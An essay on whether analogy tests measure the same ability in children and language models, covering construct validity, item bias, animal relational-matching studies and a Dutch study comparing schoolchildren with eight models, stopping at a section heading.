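# Whether analogy tests measure the same ability in children and language models

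## What it takes for one test to measure the same ability in two kinds of test-taker

Analogical reasoning is the ability to notice that two things are related in the same way as two other things, and to use that match to work out something new. Psychologists have measured it in children for decades with short problems. Researchers have recently given the same kind of problem to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. These studies usually produce a pair of scores and a headline such as "the model performs at the level of a twelve-year-old". That comparison makes sense only if the problems measure the same ability in both, which using the same questions does not guarantee.

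*Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) compared Dutch schoolchildren with eight language models on problems such as "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to what?" Psychologists write this format as A:B::C:?, where the solver supplies D. The intended answer is "chicken coop", because people keep horses in stables and chickens in coops. This is the relational answer, since it applies the relation between A and B to C. A four-year-old may well answer "egg", which is an associative answer because it goes with "chicken" regardless of how horses relate to stables.

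In the problem "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?", the answer "egg" reveals much more about how the solver reached it than "chicken coop" does. A solver can reach "chicken coop" by working out how horse and stable are related, or by ignoring them and choosing a word that goes with chicken. If there are five answer options, a blind guess is also right one time in five. Johnson and colleagues used items in which all five options go with the third term, C. This makes association a less reliable shortcut, but it can still work, because the right option may be the one that goes with C best. When they hid the first two terms, A and B, from a group of adults (a C-only test), the adults still got more than half of the items right.

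### From the item to an answer

Theories of how people solve A:B::C:? problems differ on the order of the steps and on whether some of them run in parallel. They mostly agree on what the steps are:

1. Encode the terms: call up what one knows about horses, stables and chickens.
2. Infer the relation between A and B, here "is kept in".
3. Map that relation onto C, lining up chicken with horse, to produce a D.
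4. Evaluate the result: is a coop to a chicken what a stable is to a horse?

People go through these steps consistently from about age twelve, according to the research that Johnson and colleagues review. A solver who works by association skips the second and third steps. Someone who has never heard of a coop will struggle with the first, even if they are good at the other three.

Before a language model receives the item, software cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of "100", which a model typically handles as one unit rather than three digits. The model uses the tokens it receives to compute a probability for each token that could fill a gap or come next.

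Researchers have two ways of turning those probabilities into an answer. They can give a chat-style model the analogy and a list of options and ask it to choose one. One of the Dutch items, in translation, is "tripping is to falling as picking up is to ?", with the options clean, junk, mess, room and thrift store. For older models that cannot follow such a request, Johnson and colleagues put each option in turn into the sentence "A is to B, as C is to D". They then compared the five probabilities and counted the most probable completion as the model's answer, although the model itself had not made a choice.

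Neither procedure shows whether anything like inferring and mapping took place. The four steps are a theory about people, and whether some part of a model's computation corresponds to them would have to be tested separately.

### Constructs and validity

Researchers can't observe analogical reasoning directly, so they infer the ability from test answers. Psychologists call an inferred attribute like this a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The definition mentions only people, since there was no reason in 1955 to include other test-takers.

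On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Two very different procedures can therefore measure the same thing if the network connects both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although they can't put a thermometer in the sun. So the fact that a child looks at words on a screen while a model processes tokens does not rule out a common ability. But physicists have a theory of heat that covers both stars and laboratory gases, whereas the four-step account of analogy is based on studies of people.

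Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of the intended construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. A written analogy test can therefore give meaningful scores for ten-year-olds but not for five-year-olds who cannot read it. Messick also argues that how far a score's meaning holds across groups is always a question for research, so evidence that a test measures the intended ability in schoolchildren does not establish what a language model's score on it means.

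*Validating assessments* (Sireci and Padilla, 2014) describes five sources of validity evidence recognized in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional bodies. One of them, the consequences of using a test, matters mainly when schools or employers act on the scores. The other four are relevant to comparisons between children and models.

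Evidence from content concerns whether the items cover the ability. The Dutch set includes parts and wholes, causes and effects, objects and their functions, and several other relations. A test that only paired animals with their homes would be too narrow, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

Evidence from response processes concerns what solvers do when they answer a question. Cronbach and Meehl describe a mathematics test on which many pupils go wrong because they misread the question, so a low score can't be taken as a sign of poor mathematical ability. With people, researchers can record eye movements, time the responses or ask the solver to think aloud. A text-only model has no eye movements to record, so researchers must look for evidence of process in its errors, its responses to altered items, or its internal computations.

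Evidence from internal structure concerns whether answers to the test's items are related in the way the theory predicts. If a test measures one ability, a single score per test-taker should account for most of the pattern in the answers. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined this using 1,000 language models' answers to MMLU, a widely used AI exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the total score mixes recall of facts with reasoning. The two abilities they separated, one for science and mathematics questions and one for the rest, correlated at 0.965, so they are very hard to distinguish. In analogy tests, knowing words and relating them may be just as hard to separate.

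The last kind of evidence comes from relations to other measures, which allow a rough numerical estimate of validity. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If scores on the test correlate 0.40 with scores on an arithmetic test, at least 0.40² = 16% of their reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If they correlate 0.60 with another task that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation reflects creativity. Creativity's share is then between 36% and 84%. The same reasoning applies to word analogies, with a vocabulary test in place of the arithmetic test. The construct's share has to be estimated separately for children and for models, since it could be quite different in the two groups.

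### Score differences with the wrong cause

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in test scores that comes from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Messick divides it into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history test requires more reading skill than some pupils have. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when the wording of a question gives the answer away or some test-takers have seen the material before. The two can both affect a comparison between children and models at once, and often the same feature of a test lowers one group's scores and raises the other's.

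Reading skill, for example, can affect a child's score on a printed analogy test. Johnson and colleagues left children under seven out of their analysis because most of them probably could not read well enough. A six-year-old who fails a printed item may still be able to match horses and stables with chickens and coops. Language models don't have this handicap because they learn from text.

Word knowledge is harder to deal with. Children tend to fail analogies when they do not know the things or relations involved, and a model trained on a large share of the written record has been exposed to far more words than any ten-year-old. Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. For example, communication skill contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a legitimate part of a broader "mathematical power". A researcher who wants to measure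 broad verbal reasoning may likewise include vocabulary, and a model's larger vocabulary is then a real advantage on that construct. It still isn't an advantage in relating one pair to another, which is what "analogy" suggests to most readers.

Faulty items can also distort a comparison, because there is no particular reason to expect them to lower both groups' scores equally. When two answers are defensible and the key accepts only one, whichever group chooses the other more often loses more points. Two raters working independently found errors in 17 of the 872 Dutch analogies, such as more than one correct answer or a need for knowledge that children were unlikely to have, and Johnson and colleagues removed those items. The raters checked only items with unusually high or low difficulty, so some faulty items of ordinary difficulty may remain. AI exams have the same problem. Paquin and Jain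 cite an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the exam they studied contain label errors.

A total score can hide all of this. For example, a child and a model could both score six out of ten on the same set of analogies.

| Items | What they are like | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Everyday words, with a tempting wrong option that goes with C | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 5–6 | Everyday words, no tempting wrong option | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
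| 7–10 | Rare words, no tempting wrong option | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In this invented example, the child and the model agree on two items and differ on the other eight. Their scores tie only because of how many items of each kind the test contains. If the test's designer replaced items 7 to 10 with four more like items 1 to 4, the same child would probably score ten out of ten and the same model two.

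Real answer patterns do differ, though less starkly. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of 258 experiments on human commonsense reasoning, includes responses from people and 50 language models. On the text experiments, the answers of half the human participants account for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers (an R² of 0.93), while the best models' answers account for 59% of the variation in people's answers. Larger and newer models come closer to people, and commonsense judgments are not analogies, so the gap on any particular analogy test could be wider or narrower.

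### Item difficulty, and when an item is fair to both groups

To get beyond totals, one needs a way of talking about ability and difficulty separately. The simplest is the Rasch model, a formula for the chance that a test-taker with ability θ gets an item with difficulty β right:

P = e^(θ−β) / (1 + e^(θ−β))

The Dutch children's data come from an online learning platform that bases its ratings on this formula. After each answer, the platform adjusts the child's ability rating and the item's difficulty rating, much as chess federations adjust players' ratings after a game, so that both are on one scale.

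If a group of test-takers has ability 0 and an item has difficulty β = 0, then e^0 = 1 and each of them solves the item with probability P = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. A second group might also have ability 0 but find the same item one unit easier, perhaps because they all know a word that the first group has to guess at. For them β = −1, so e^1 ≈ 2.72 and P ≈ 2.72/3.72 ≈ 0.73, even though their ability is the same as the first group's.

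The formula is a simplification. It gives a solver three units below an item's difficulty about a 5% chance of answering correctly, but random guessing among five options succeeds 20% of the time. The basic point also holds in more elaborate versions, which add a minimum chance of success to account for guessing or let some items separate strong from weak solvers more sharply than others.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. *A DIF Primer* (2003), from the testing organization ETS, and Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* both include equal ability in the definition, a condition that is easy to overlook. Twelve-year-olds get more analogies right than seven-year-olds, but an item shows signs of bias only if it is easier for one age group when twelve-year-olds and seven-year-olds of the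 same ability are compared. A single pair of test-takers is not enough to diagnose DIF. Two solvers who each had a 60% chance of answering each item correctly would disagree on about five items in ten by luck alone, so the eight disagreements in the table above don't support a conclusion without data from many more children and models.

Measurement invariance is the condition in which this sort of thing does not happen: test-takers of equal ability get the same expected scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the formal version from the statistician William Meredith:

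F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability, y for a particular level of it, g for the group, and F for the distribution of the answers. Once you know a test-taker's ability, knowing whether it is a child or a model doesn't help you predict its answers. For an item scored right or wrong, this means that children and models of equal ability are equally likely to get it right. Under one weaker form, metric invariance, an item tracks the ability equally strongly in both groups but may still be easier for one of them, so metric invariance is not enough for comparing average scores.

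Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as necessary for comparing groups, which seems right, but it is not sufficient. A test that measured only vocabulary, and measured it equally well in children and models, would still be invariant. Checks for invariance also miss any advantage that is the same on every item. The Rasch formula contains only the difference θ − β, so an item that is one unit easier for models looks exactly like a group of models that is one unit more able. A biased item shows up only in comparison with the other items. Suppose ten items all have difficulty 0 for children. If one of them is a unit easier for models, equally able groups will average 5.0 and 5.2, and that item will stand out. If all ten are a unit easier, the groups will average 5.0 and 7.3, and no item will stand out. Statistics on the answers alone then cannot distinguish an advantage in reasoning from, say,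 an advantage in vocabulary that helps equally on every item. That would require a separate measure of vocabulary, or evidence about how the solvers arrive at their answers.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop reading human traits into models' scores on human tests. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They object that test developers calibrate human tests on a population to which the model doesn't belong, and that the construct itself may not apply to models. The robot arm comparison is a little too strong for analogy tests, because we know that a robot arm has no heart, while whether language models reason by analogy is in dispute. Their main example is also personality tests, which have no correct answers, whereas a model that answers "chicken coop" to an analogy question has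 at least got something right. But they are right to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the two scores measure the same trait.

### Why psychologists talk of "cross-species" comparisons

Some psychologists have borrowed the phrase "cross-species comparisons" to describe testing language models against humans. It comes from the study of animal minds, where researchers have spent over a century giving one kind of creature tests designed for another. The philosopher Cameron Buckner used it in the title of a 2013 paper on animal cognition, which *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) cites in discussing how to test language models. Language models are not a species, but the psychologists who use the phrase mostly want the methods developed for comparing species.

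Voudouris and colleagues describe two cases that show why. In the first, researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed a dog the empty container. Dogs did poorly at finding the reward, and the researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the moving container distracted the dogs, which in Messick's terms is irrelevant difficulty, and studies with other measures now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. The second case is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues its owner gave unknowingly, which is irrelevant easiness.

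Babies raise similar problems, since they cannot follow spoken instructions either. In a 2025 keynote, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommended studying babies, animals and AI systems with experimental methods from developmental and comparative psychology.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner observes that AI researchers scrutinize the machine's performance much more than the human's, so the machine ends up being compared with an idealized person. The adults who got more than half of the Dutch analogies right without seeing A and B show that people can also answer correctly without working out the analogy. A twelve-year-old's "chicken coop" might be mere association, just as a model's might, so a fair comparison has to run the same check on both.

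## Earlier disputes over apes and young children

Psychologists disagreed about what analogy tests measure long before language models could take them. Some apes, monkeys and pigeons pass a relation-matching test, but critics suspect they do so without noticing any relation. Many young children fail analogy tests, but critics of those tests suspect the children have an ability that the tests don't detect.

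### Matching pairs to pairs

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack described relational matching-to-sample, a test that needs no words. The subject sees a sample card with two objects on it and chooses between two other cards. If the sample shows two identical objects, such as two apples, the correct choice is another identical pair, say two bottles, rather than a cork and a spoon. If the two sample objects differ, the correct choice is the mismatched pair. In the standard version neither choice card shows an object from the sample, so looking for a familiar object doesn't help. Premack regarded the task as an implicit form of analogy because the subject has to see that X is to X as A is to A.

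Premack's group had taught a chimpanzee named Sarah to use pieces of plastic as words, including symbols for "same" and "different". Sarah passed the test and chimpanzees without language training failed it, which suggested that an animal needs a symbol for a relation before it can compare one relation with another. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that three chimpanzees with no language training did as well as Sarah. The researchers attributed the earlier difference between Sarah and the other chimpanzees to experience with arbitrary tokens that consistently stood for relations, rather than to language as such.

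Chimpanzees with symbol training have passed the task in as few as 32 trials, according to Christie and Gentner (2014), while rhesus macaques failed even after practice at telling same from different. However, three orangutans and a gorilla passed a version of it in 2003 without symbol training.

### Variety as a shortcut

These results don't show how the animals chose their cards. A card with identical objects also looks less varied than a card with different ones. An animal could pick the choice card closest to the sample in how varied it looks, and score as well as an animal that had grasped the relation.

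Researchers measure this variety as entropy, a quantity from information theory that models the number of bits needed to encode the items in a display. Take a card with N icons, of which s are copies of a single icon and the other d are all unique. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children’s representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, compute its entropy as

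H = −(d/N) log₂(1/N) − (s/N) log₂(s/N)

A card whose icons are all identical has an entropy of 0, however many icons it has. A card with sixteen different icons has an entropy of log₂16 = 4, and one with two different icons has an entropy of log₂2 = 1. The entropy gap between "same" and "different" cards is therefore four times as large with sixteen icons as with two.

This shortcut can be tested by switching from cards with sixteen icons to cards with two. An animal that has learned the relation should still apply it, because "all the same" and "all different" mean the same thing at either size. An animal that goes by variety should struggle, mainly with mismatched pairs, because identical icons have zero entropy at any size.

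Pigeons and baboons mostly behave as the entropy account predicts. In a simpler task, where the animal gives one response to "same" displays and another to "different" ones, both species learned the task with sixteen icons and could still do it with eight, but not with two. Pigeons tended to give the "same" response to two different icons. Both species struggled to tell sixteen identical icons from a display of thirteen identical icons and three odd ones, which has an entropy of about 1. Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, found that entropy described baboons' responses better than several rival measures. They also jittered and blurred the icons, and the results suggested that the baboons were not simply responding to how orderly the displays looked.

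In *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young tested relational matching directly in two baboons and two humans. All four learned to match displays of sixteen icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the humans' scores barely changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were identical, but dropped to chance when they differed. This pattern is hard to explain if the baboons had learned to match relations.

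Two people are too few to represent human performance, though, and their choices also seemed to follow entropy when the sample mixed identical and different icons.

### The same cards in front of children

Hochmann and colleagues ran the task with preschool children and a much larger group of adults. For the children, the experimenter laid out two choice cards, said that they did not go together because they were not alike, and asked which of them went with a third card. Each child had eight training trials with correction, then test trials without it. Guessing would give an average score of 50%. The table shows the average test scores for 24 children per age group in each experiment, based on eight trials per child.

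| Test cards | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, after training on pairs | not tested | 54% (chance) | 71% |
| Sixteen icons, all alike or all different | 66% | 86% | not tested |
| Pairs, after training on sixteen icons | 54% (chance) | 67% | 73% |
| Sixteen icons, all alike or thirteen alike | 52% (chance) | 65% | not tested |
| Pairs, after training on those thirteen-alike cards | 49% (chance) | 67% | not tested |

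The three-year-olds performed much like the baboons. They beat chance with sixteen icons, when the entropy gap was 4, but failed with pairs, where it is 1. They could have failed with pairs because of the smaller entropy gap, or because a relation is harder to notice with fewer icons. Cards with thirteen identical icons out of sixteen help to separate these explanations, because they keep the number of icons the same but reduce the entropy gap to about 1. The three-year-olds also failed with these cards.

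The lopsided pattern also appeared when children moved from sixteen icons to pairs. Across the three age groups, scores fell from 83% to 61% on mismatched samples and from 77% to 68% (not a statistically significant change) on identical samples.

The average scores of older children are misleading. The 24 five-year-olds trained on pairs averaged 71%, but seven of them got all eight test trials right, and the other 17 averaged 60%, which was not reliably above chance. When asked to explain their choices, the children with perfect scores nearly always said something like "the pictures are the same on both cards", and none of the others did. The seven had therefore worked out the rule, and the other 17 probably had not.

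The adults did the sixteen-icon version online. Ninety-six of 98 got every all-alike and all-different test trial right, and nearly all chose correctly on the first trial, before any feedback. Their choices on mixed displays did not follow entropy, and most of them explained their choices in terms of sameness and difference. So adults and three-year-olds both score above chance on essentially the same cards, but apparently by different means. The evidence suggests that most of the three-year-olds were not using a weaker form of the adults' ability, so the two groups' scores probably don't measure levels of a single ability.

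This evidence has some gaps. Hochmann and colleagues did not run the strongest control from the animal studies, which compares different mixtures of icons that have the same entropy. They conclude only that young children use some continuous property of the display that at least correlates with entropy. Shivaram et al. (2026) also note that three-year-olds fail the task without special support, even though infants a few months old can form abstract concepts of same and different. Infants may notice a relation without being able to use it to choose a card.

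### How much a pass can show

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, had already taken the sceptical argument further. In their view only humans reason about relations between relations in a systematic way, and relational matching could not show otherwise "even in principle". A subject can pass in two steps:

1. Reduce the sample to a single quantity, its degree of variety.
2. Apply a rule such as "if the variety is low, choose the card with low variety".

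By the second step, the relation between the objects has dropped out. All that remains is one number for each card.

Their second objection does not depend on the entropy measurements. Sameness is a visible relation, and the two objects in it play the same part. In most analogies the terms play different parts and need not look alike. In "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?", the horse is the occupant and the stable is its housing, and a stable resembles a chicken coop more in function than in appearance. A subject that really did match sameness to sameness would still not have shown that it could solve this kind of analogy. This seems logically right to me, and it applies to people as well. A five-year-old who passes relational matching has not shown that ability either, so the evidence for it has to come from other tests.

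In 1981, Premack's group reported giving Sarah tests closer to ordinary analogies. In one set, she compared changes between geometric shapes, such as a large and a small triangle with a large and a small crescent. Follow-up experiments in 2001 varied the size, color, shape and filling of the figures separately. They showed that Sarah tracked how many features changed within a pair, regardless of which ones. A person sees a change of color and shape as different from a change of size and filling, but Sarah treated them as equivalent because each involved two changes.

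The other set used everyday objects, as in "padlock is to key as tin can is to can opener", where counting visible changes is less likely to work. Penn and colleagues doubt Sarah's success here for several reasons. Nobody has replicated it, with Sarah or any other animal. Sarah's researchers accepted that a feature-based strategy could explain one of the two experiments. In the other, Sarah only had to judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, and she had long experience with the objects. It is also unclear how she understood items such as "torn cloth is to needle and thread as torn paper is to tape".

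Some commentators thought Penn and colleagues went too far. Wasserman, whose own work had supplied much of the entropy evidence, replied in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that Penn's group may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) called it premature to trace all the differences between humans and other animals to one trait.

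In *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems*, Fagot and Thompson (2011) reported that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match pairs, the version of the task that baboons had previously failed. Five of the six could then do it with new shapes, even when the wrong card shared a shape with the sample. That rules out matching by object, but not matching by entropy. Hochmann and colleagues note that such successes took massive training, in some cases more than 35,000 trials, which may have taught the animals to detect a smaller difference in variety.

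Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested the entropy account directly. They trained eight baboons and eight humans to match displays of four shapes that were all alike (AAAA, entropy 0) or all different (ABCD, entropy 2). All the baboons had already succeeded at matching pairs. The researchers then added mixed samples that had no correct answer. They reasoned that a subject relying on entropy would match AAAB to the identical display, because AAAB's entropy of 0.81 is closer to 0 than to 2, and would show no preference between the displays when given AABB, whose entropy of 1 is halfway between them. Instead, both species matched all the mixed samples to the "different" display more often than chance, and the two species' response patterns correlated at 0.998.

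Flemming and colleagues call this the first conclusive demonstration of its kind in animals other than apes. It is evidence against the idea that baboons and people always sort such displays differently. But the prediction assumes that animals perceive entropy on an even scale, so that a step from 0 to 1 looks as big as a step from 1 to 2. For many quantities, a given step is easier to notice near the bottom of the scale. Hochmann and colleagues therefore expect responses to follow the logarithm of entropy, and they fitted children's choices with log(entropy + 1). On that scale, AAAB is 54% of the way from AAAA to ABCD, AABB is 63% and AABC is 83%. A baboon going by entropy would then lean towards "different" on all three, more strongly as variety increased, which is roughly what the baboons did.

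Entropy can't be the whole explanation, because it ignores the order of the shapes. Both species performed at chance when the odd shape in a display like AAAB was at either end, so their overall preference for "different" came from displays with the odd shape in the middle. The experiment doesn't show whether the baboons were sorting by category, by variety or by some mixture of the two. It also doesn't address the objection that sameness is a much simpler relation than "is kept in".

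The human side of the contrast is also less clear than Penn and colleagues suggest. They say people sharply distinguish displays with no variety from displays with any, but only 28 of the 98 adults tested by Hochmann and colleagues sorted mixed displays that way, even allowing for one error. The others seem to have matched each mixed display to the choice card it resembled more.

### Whether young children lack the reasoning or the knowledge

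With young children, the doubts are mostly about how to interpret failure. A four-year-old who says that horse is to stable as chicken is to egg may be unable to compare relations, or she may just not know where chickens live.

According to the research that Johnson and colleagues review, children's answers shift gradually between about four and eight years of age from relying on surface similarity and association to relying on relations. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave this pattern its usual name, the relational shift, in 1988. Several causes could produce it. Children's reasoning itself might mature. They might also learn more about the world, and so come to know relations that they could always have compared in principle.

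Usha Goswami and Ann Brown argued in studies published in 1989 and 1990 that young children's success at analogies depends on what they know. Penn and colleagues, who are reluctant to credit anyone with analogical reasoning, cite these studies as evidence that preschool children understand that a bird is related to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The animals and their homes don't look alike, and the relation runs in one direction, so this is much closer to a full analogy than matching identical pairs.

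The important step in this line of research is to test separately whether the child knows the relation in each analogy. Suppose a child gets five out of ten picture analogies right, with four options for each, and a separate test shows that she knows the relation in only four of them. If she reasoned perfectly whenever she knew the relation and guessed otherwise, she would average 4 + 6 × ¼ = 5.5 correct answers, so her score of five is no sign of weak reasoning. If she had known all ten relations, the same score would mean that something other than a lack of knowledge caused her errors.

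Pictures also remove the need to read. Johnson and colleagues report that children as young as three can solve these problems when researchers use pictures, give clear instructions and make sure the children have the knowledge they need. They cite, among other studies, one from 2020 in which Mariel Goddu and colleagues gave preschoolers problems about causes and effects.

Gentner's position is closer to Goswami and Brown's than is usually suggested. Johnson and colleagues cite both for the view that growing knowledge helps to drive the shift. The type of relation also affects difficulty. Robert Sternberg and Georgia Nigro's 1980 work is among the evidence that children, like adults, find analogies about categories easier than those about causes or about parts and wholes, provided they know enough about the subject. The shift may therefore appear later on a test of mostly causal items than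 on one about categories.

### When knowing the relation is not enough

Lack of knowledge can't explain every failure, because some children know a relation and still don't use it. Hochmann and colleagues report that about half of three-year-olds and virtually all four-year-olds learning English understand the words "same" and "different" and can apply them to pairs of objects. Yet most of the four-year-olds in their experiments failed to match pairs by whether the objects in each were the same or different.

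One reason may be that individual objects distract them. For example, some children justified their choices by saying that a picture on each card was round. Gentner's group has found that young children tend to look for similarities between objects before they consider relations. Seeing several examples of the same relation in a row makes the relation more noticeable and improves their performance. Christie and Gentner also found that three- and four-year-olds were better at matching identical pairs if an earlier task had prompted them to use the words "same" and "different".

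Young children also struggle with analogies because these problems make heavy demands on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and on inhibition, the capacity to hold back a tempting response. To solve "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?" a child has to remember the first relation while resisting "egg". In 2006, Lindsey Richland and colleagues studied these demands with scene analogies, in which children match objects across two pictured scenes. Their results and eye-tracking studies are part of the evidence that children up to about eight have trouble ignoring distractors and keeping track of all parts of the problem. Children do better when researchers make them look at the first pair before the rest, or help them process the problem in other ways.

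It is debatable whether these demands are part of analogical reasoning. Holding one relation in mind while applying it elsewhere seems close to the core of the ability, and a test without this requirement would hardly be an analogy test. Resisting an especially attractive wrong picture seems less essential, since the test designer decides how attractive to make it. Two researchers could agree on every result and still disagree on whether a five-year-old who chooses that picture can reason by analogy, because they define analogical reasoning differently.

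### Two checks that came out of the disputes

The work with children produced the knowledge check, which must test the relation itself to be useful. A child may recognize a nest without knowing that birds live in it, so a vocabulary test would overestimate her relevant knowledge. The check also must not require her to compare two relations, or it becomes a second analogy test. Although a good check can show that a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge, it can't show that a correct answer came from reasoning.

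To tell whether correct answers come from analogical reasoning or a shortcut, researchers need a control that tests for the shortcut. One kind of control removes the information that only analogical reasoning requires. The C-only test does this for word analogies by hiding A and B. If a group scores as well on the control as on the full test, its score on the full test is no evidence of reasoning. Another kind keeps the relation but weakens the cue that the shortcut relies on, as researchers did when they reduced the number of icons from sixteen to two.

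Controls of this kind depend on researchers correctly guessing which shortcut a subject might use. Few people would have predicted that a chimpanzee would count feature changes, and a control for some other strategy would have missed it. The guess also has to be precise. Flemming and colleagues' result is strong evidence against an entropy explanation if entropy is measured on an even scale, but much weaker evidence if the scale is logarithmic.

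The balance between these checks should probably differ for children and language models. Lack of knowledge will seldom explain a model's failures on a children's test, but the word associations in its training text give it more ways than a child has to answer correctly without comparing relations.

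## Dutch word analogies given to 14,006 children and eight models

Johnson and colleagues describe their Dutch study as the first to compare children and language models directly on word analogies. All eight models scored at least about as well as the oldest children, and three scored about as well as adults. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do. They gave the C-only test to both models and adults, so they have more evidence on this point than most such comparisons. However, that evidence supports their conclusion less well than it first appears to.

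### A game that adjusts to the player

The children did the analogies as a game on Prowise Learn, an online platform where pupils at more than 2,000 Dutch elementary schools practice reading, writing and arithmetic. A typical item is "lawyer is to defending as teacher is to ?", and the answer is "educating".

In June 2021 Johnson and colleagues extracted the records of 14,006 children aged 7 to 12. Each had solved at least 20 items and had played since the start of the school year. The researchers left out older children because most had probably repeated a grade. The average age was 10.7 years with a standard deviation of 1.15, so there must be few seven-year-olds.

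The platform picks items that a child has a 65 to 85% chance of solving, which under the Rasch formula are between about 0.6 and 1.7 units below the child's ability rating. Stronger players therefore get harder items, and the raw percentage of correct answers would be much the same at age seven as at twelve. Yet Johnson and colleagues report accuracies as low as 10% for seven-year-olds on some sets of items. They don't describe how they computed these figures, but almost the only way to get them is to use the formula to calculate the predicted chance of success from the children's ratings and the items' difficulties.

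If so, a seven-year-old's score on the hard items is largely a prediction, because the game seldom gave those items to seven-year-olds. The models did answer them.

The predictions can't be more accurate than the difficulty ratings they are based on, and it is unclear how accurate those are. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Stevenson and colleagues call the ratings' standard errors small, but a footnote gives an average of 4.63 units. The ratings run from −11.27 to 8.14, so the 95% confidence interval for an item of average difficulty would cover most of that range. The footnote may contain a misprint, but if it doesn't, the age-by-age figures are much less certain than they look.

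For an adult benchmark, the researchers recruited 120 Dutch speakers online. Each solved 30 full analogies and another 30 items with A and B hidden, which gave about four adult answers per item. The researchers then excluded three people who got fewer than half the items right and one who did not rule out having used AI tools.

### What reading may have cost the children

Leaving out children under seven removes those who could hardly read the items, but it doesn't remove the effect of reading skill on the other children's scores, since reading keeps improving throughout elementary school. Better reading could explain part of the rise in scores from age seven to twelve.

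Studies of tests read aloud give a rough idea of how large that part might be. If pupils do better on a mathematics test when someone reads the questions to them, reading was lowering their scores on a test not meant to measure it. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) pooled 19 studies and found small gains in mathematics. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) reports that the average gain was 0.13 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.08 for students without. A gain of 0.08 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

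Students with disabilities gained 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests when the tests were read aloud, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 71st. This gain is less relevant to analogies, because reading the test aloud removes some of the reading it is supposed to measure.

Tindal also reviews Li's 2014 analysis of 23 studies, which found stronger effects in elementary school than in middle school and no significant effects in high school. Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with a US reading test. Fourth graders with specific learning disabilities gained the most, 5.8 points on average. Fourth graders without disabilities also scored higher, and the results for eighth graders were weaker.

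More recent evidence suggests that the benefit is concentrated among weak pupils. Education Week (2026) reported that about 2,000 of 26,000 eighth graders used a text-to-speech button on a geometry problem in a US mathematics test. Among the lowest performers who used it, accuracy rose with listening time, up to about 25 seconds. Digital Promise's *When Text-to-Speech Helps in Math—and When It Does Not* (2026) reports no consistent relationship among proficient and advanced students. The pupils chose whether to listen, so the button may not have caused the difference.

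None of these researchers tested word analogies. An analogy contains far less text than a mathematics word problem, but a child who misreads a single word can get the item wrong. Having to read probably lowers the scores of most 11- and 12-year-olds very little, and those of seven-year-olds and weak readers considerably more. Test publishers seem to agree about the youngest. According to Riverside Insights' *Structure of the Assessment*, the CogAT, a reasoning test used in American schools, requires no reading from kindergarten to grade 2, apart from one optional subtest. *Verbal Battery Subtest Items*, also from Riverside Insights, shows that the CogAT's analogies use pictures at those levels and written words from about grade 3. The Dutch seven-year-olds got written analogies about a year earlier than that.

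Speed may add to the problem, because only the children were timed. Prowise Learn uses response times to improve its ability ratings, so a child who reasons well but reads slowly may get a lower rating.

### The 17 faulty items

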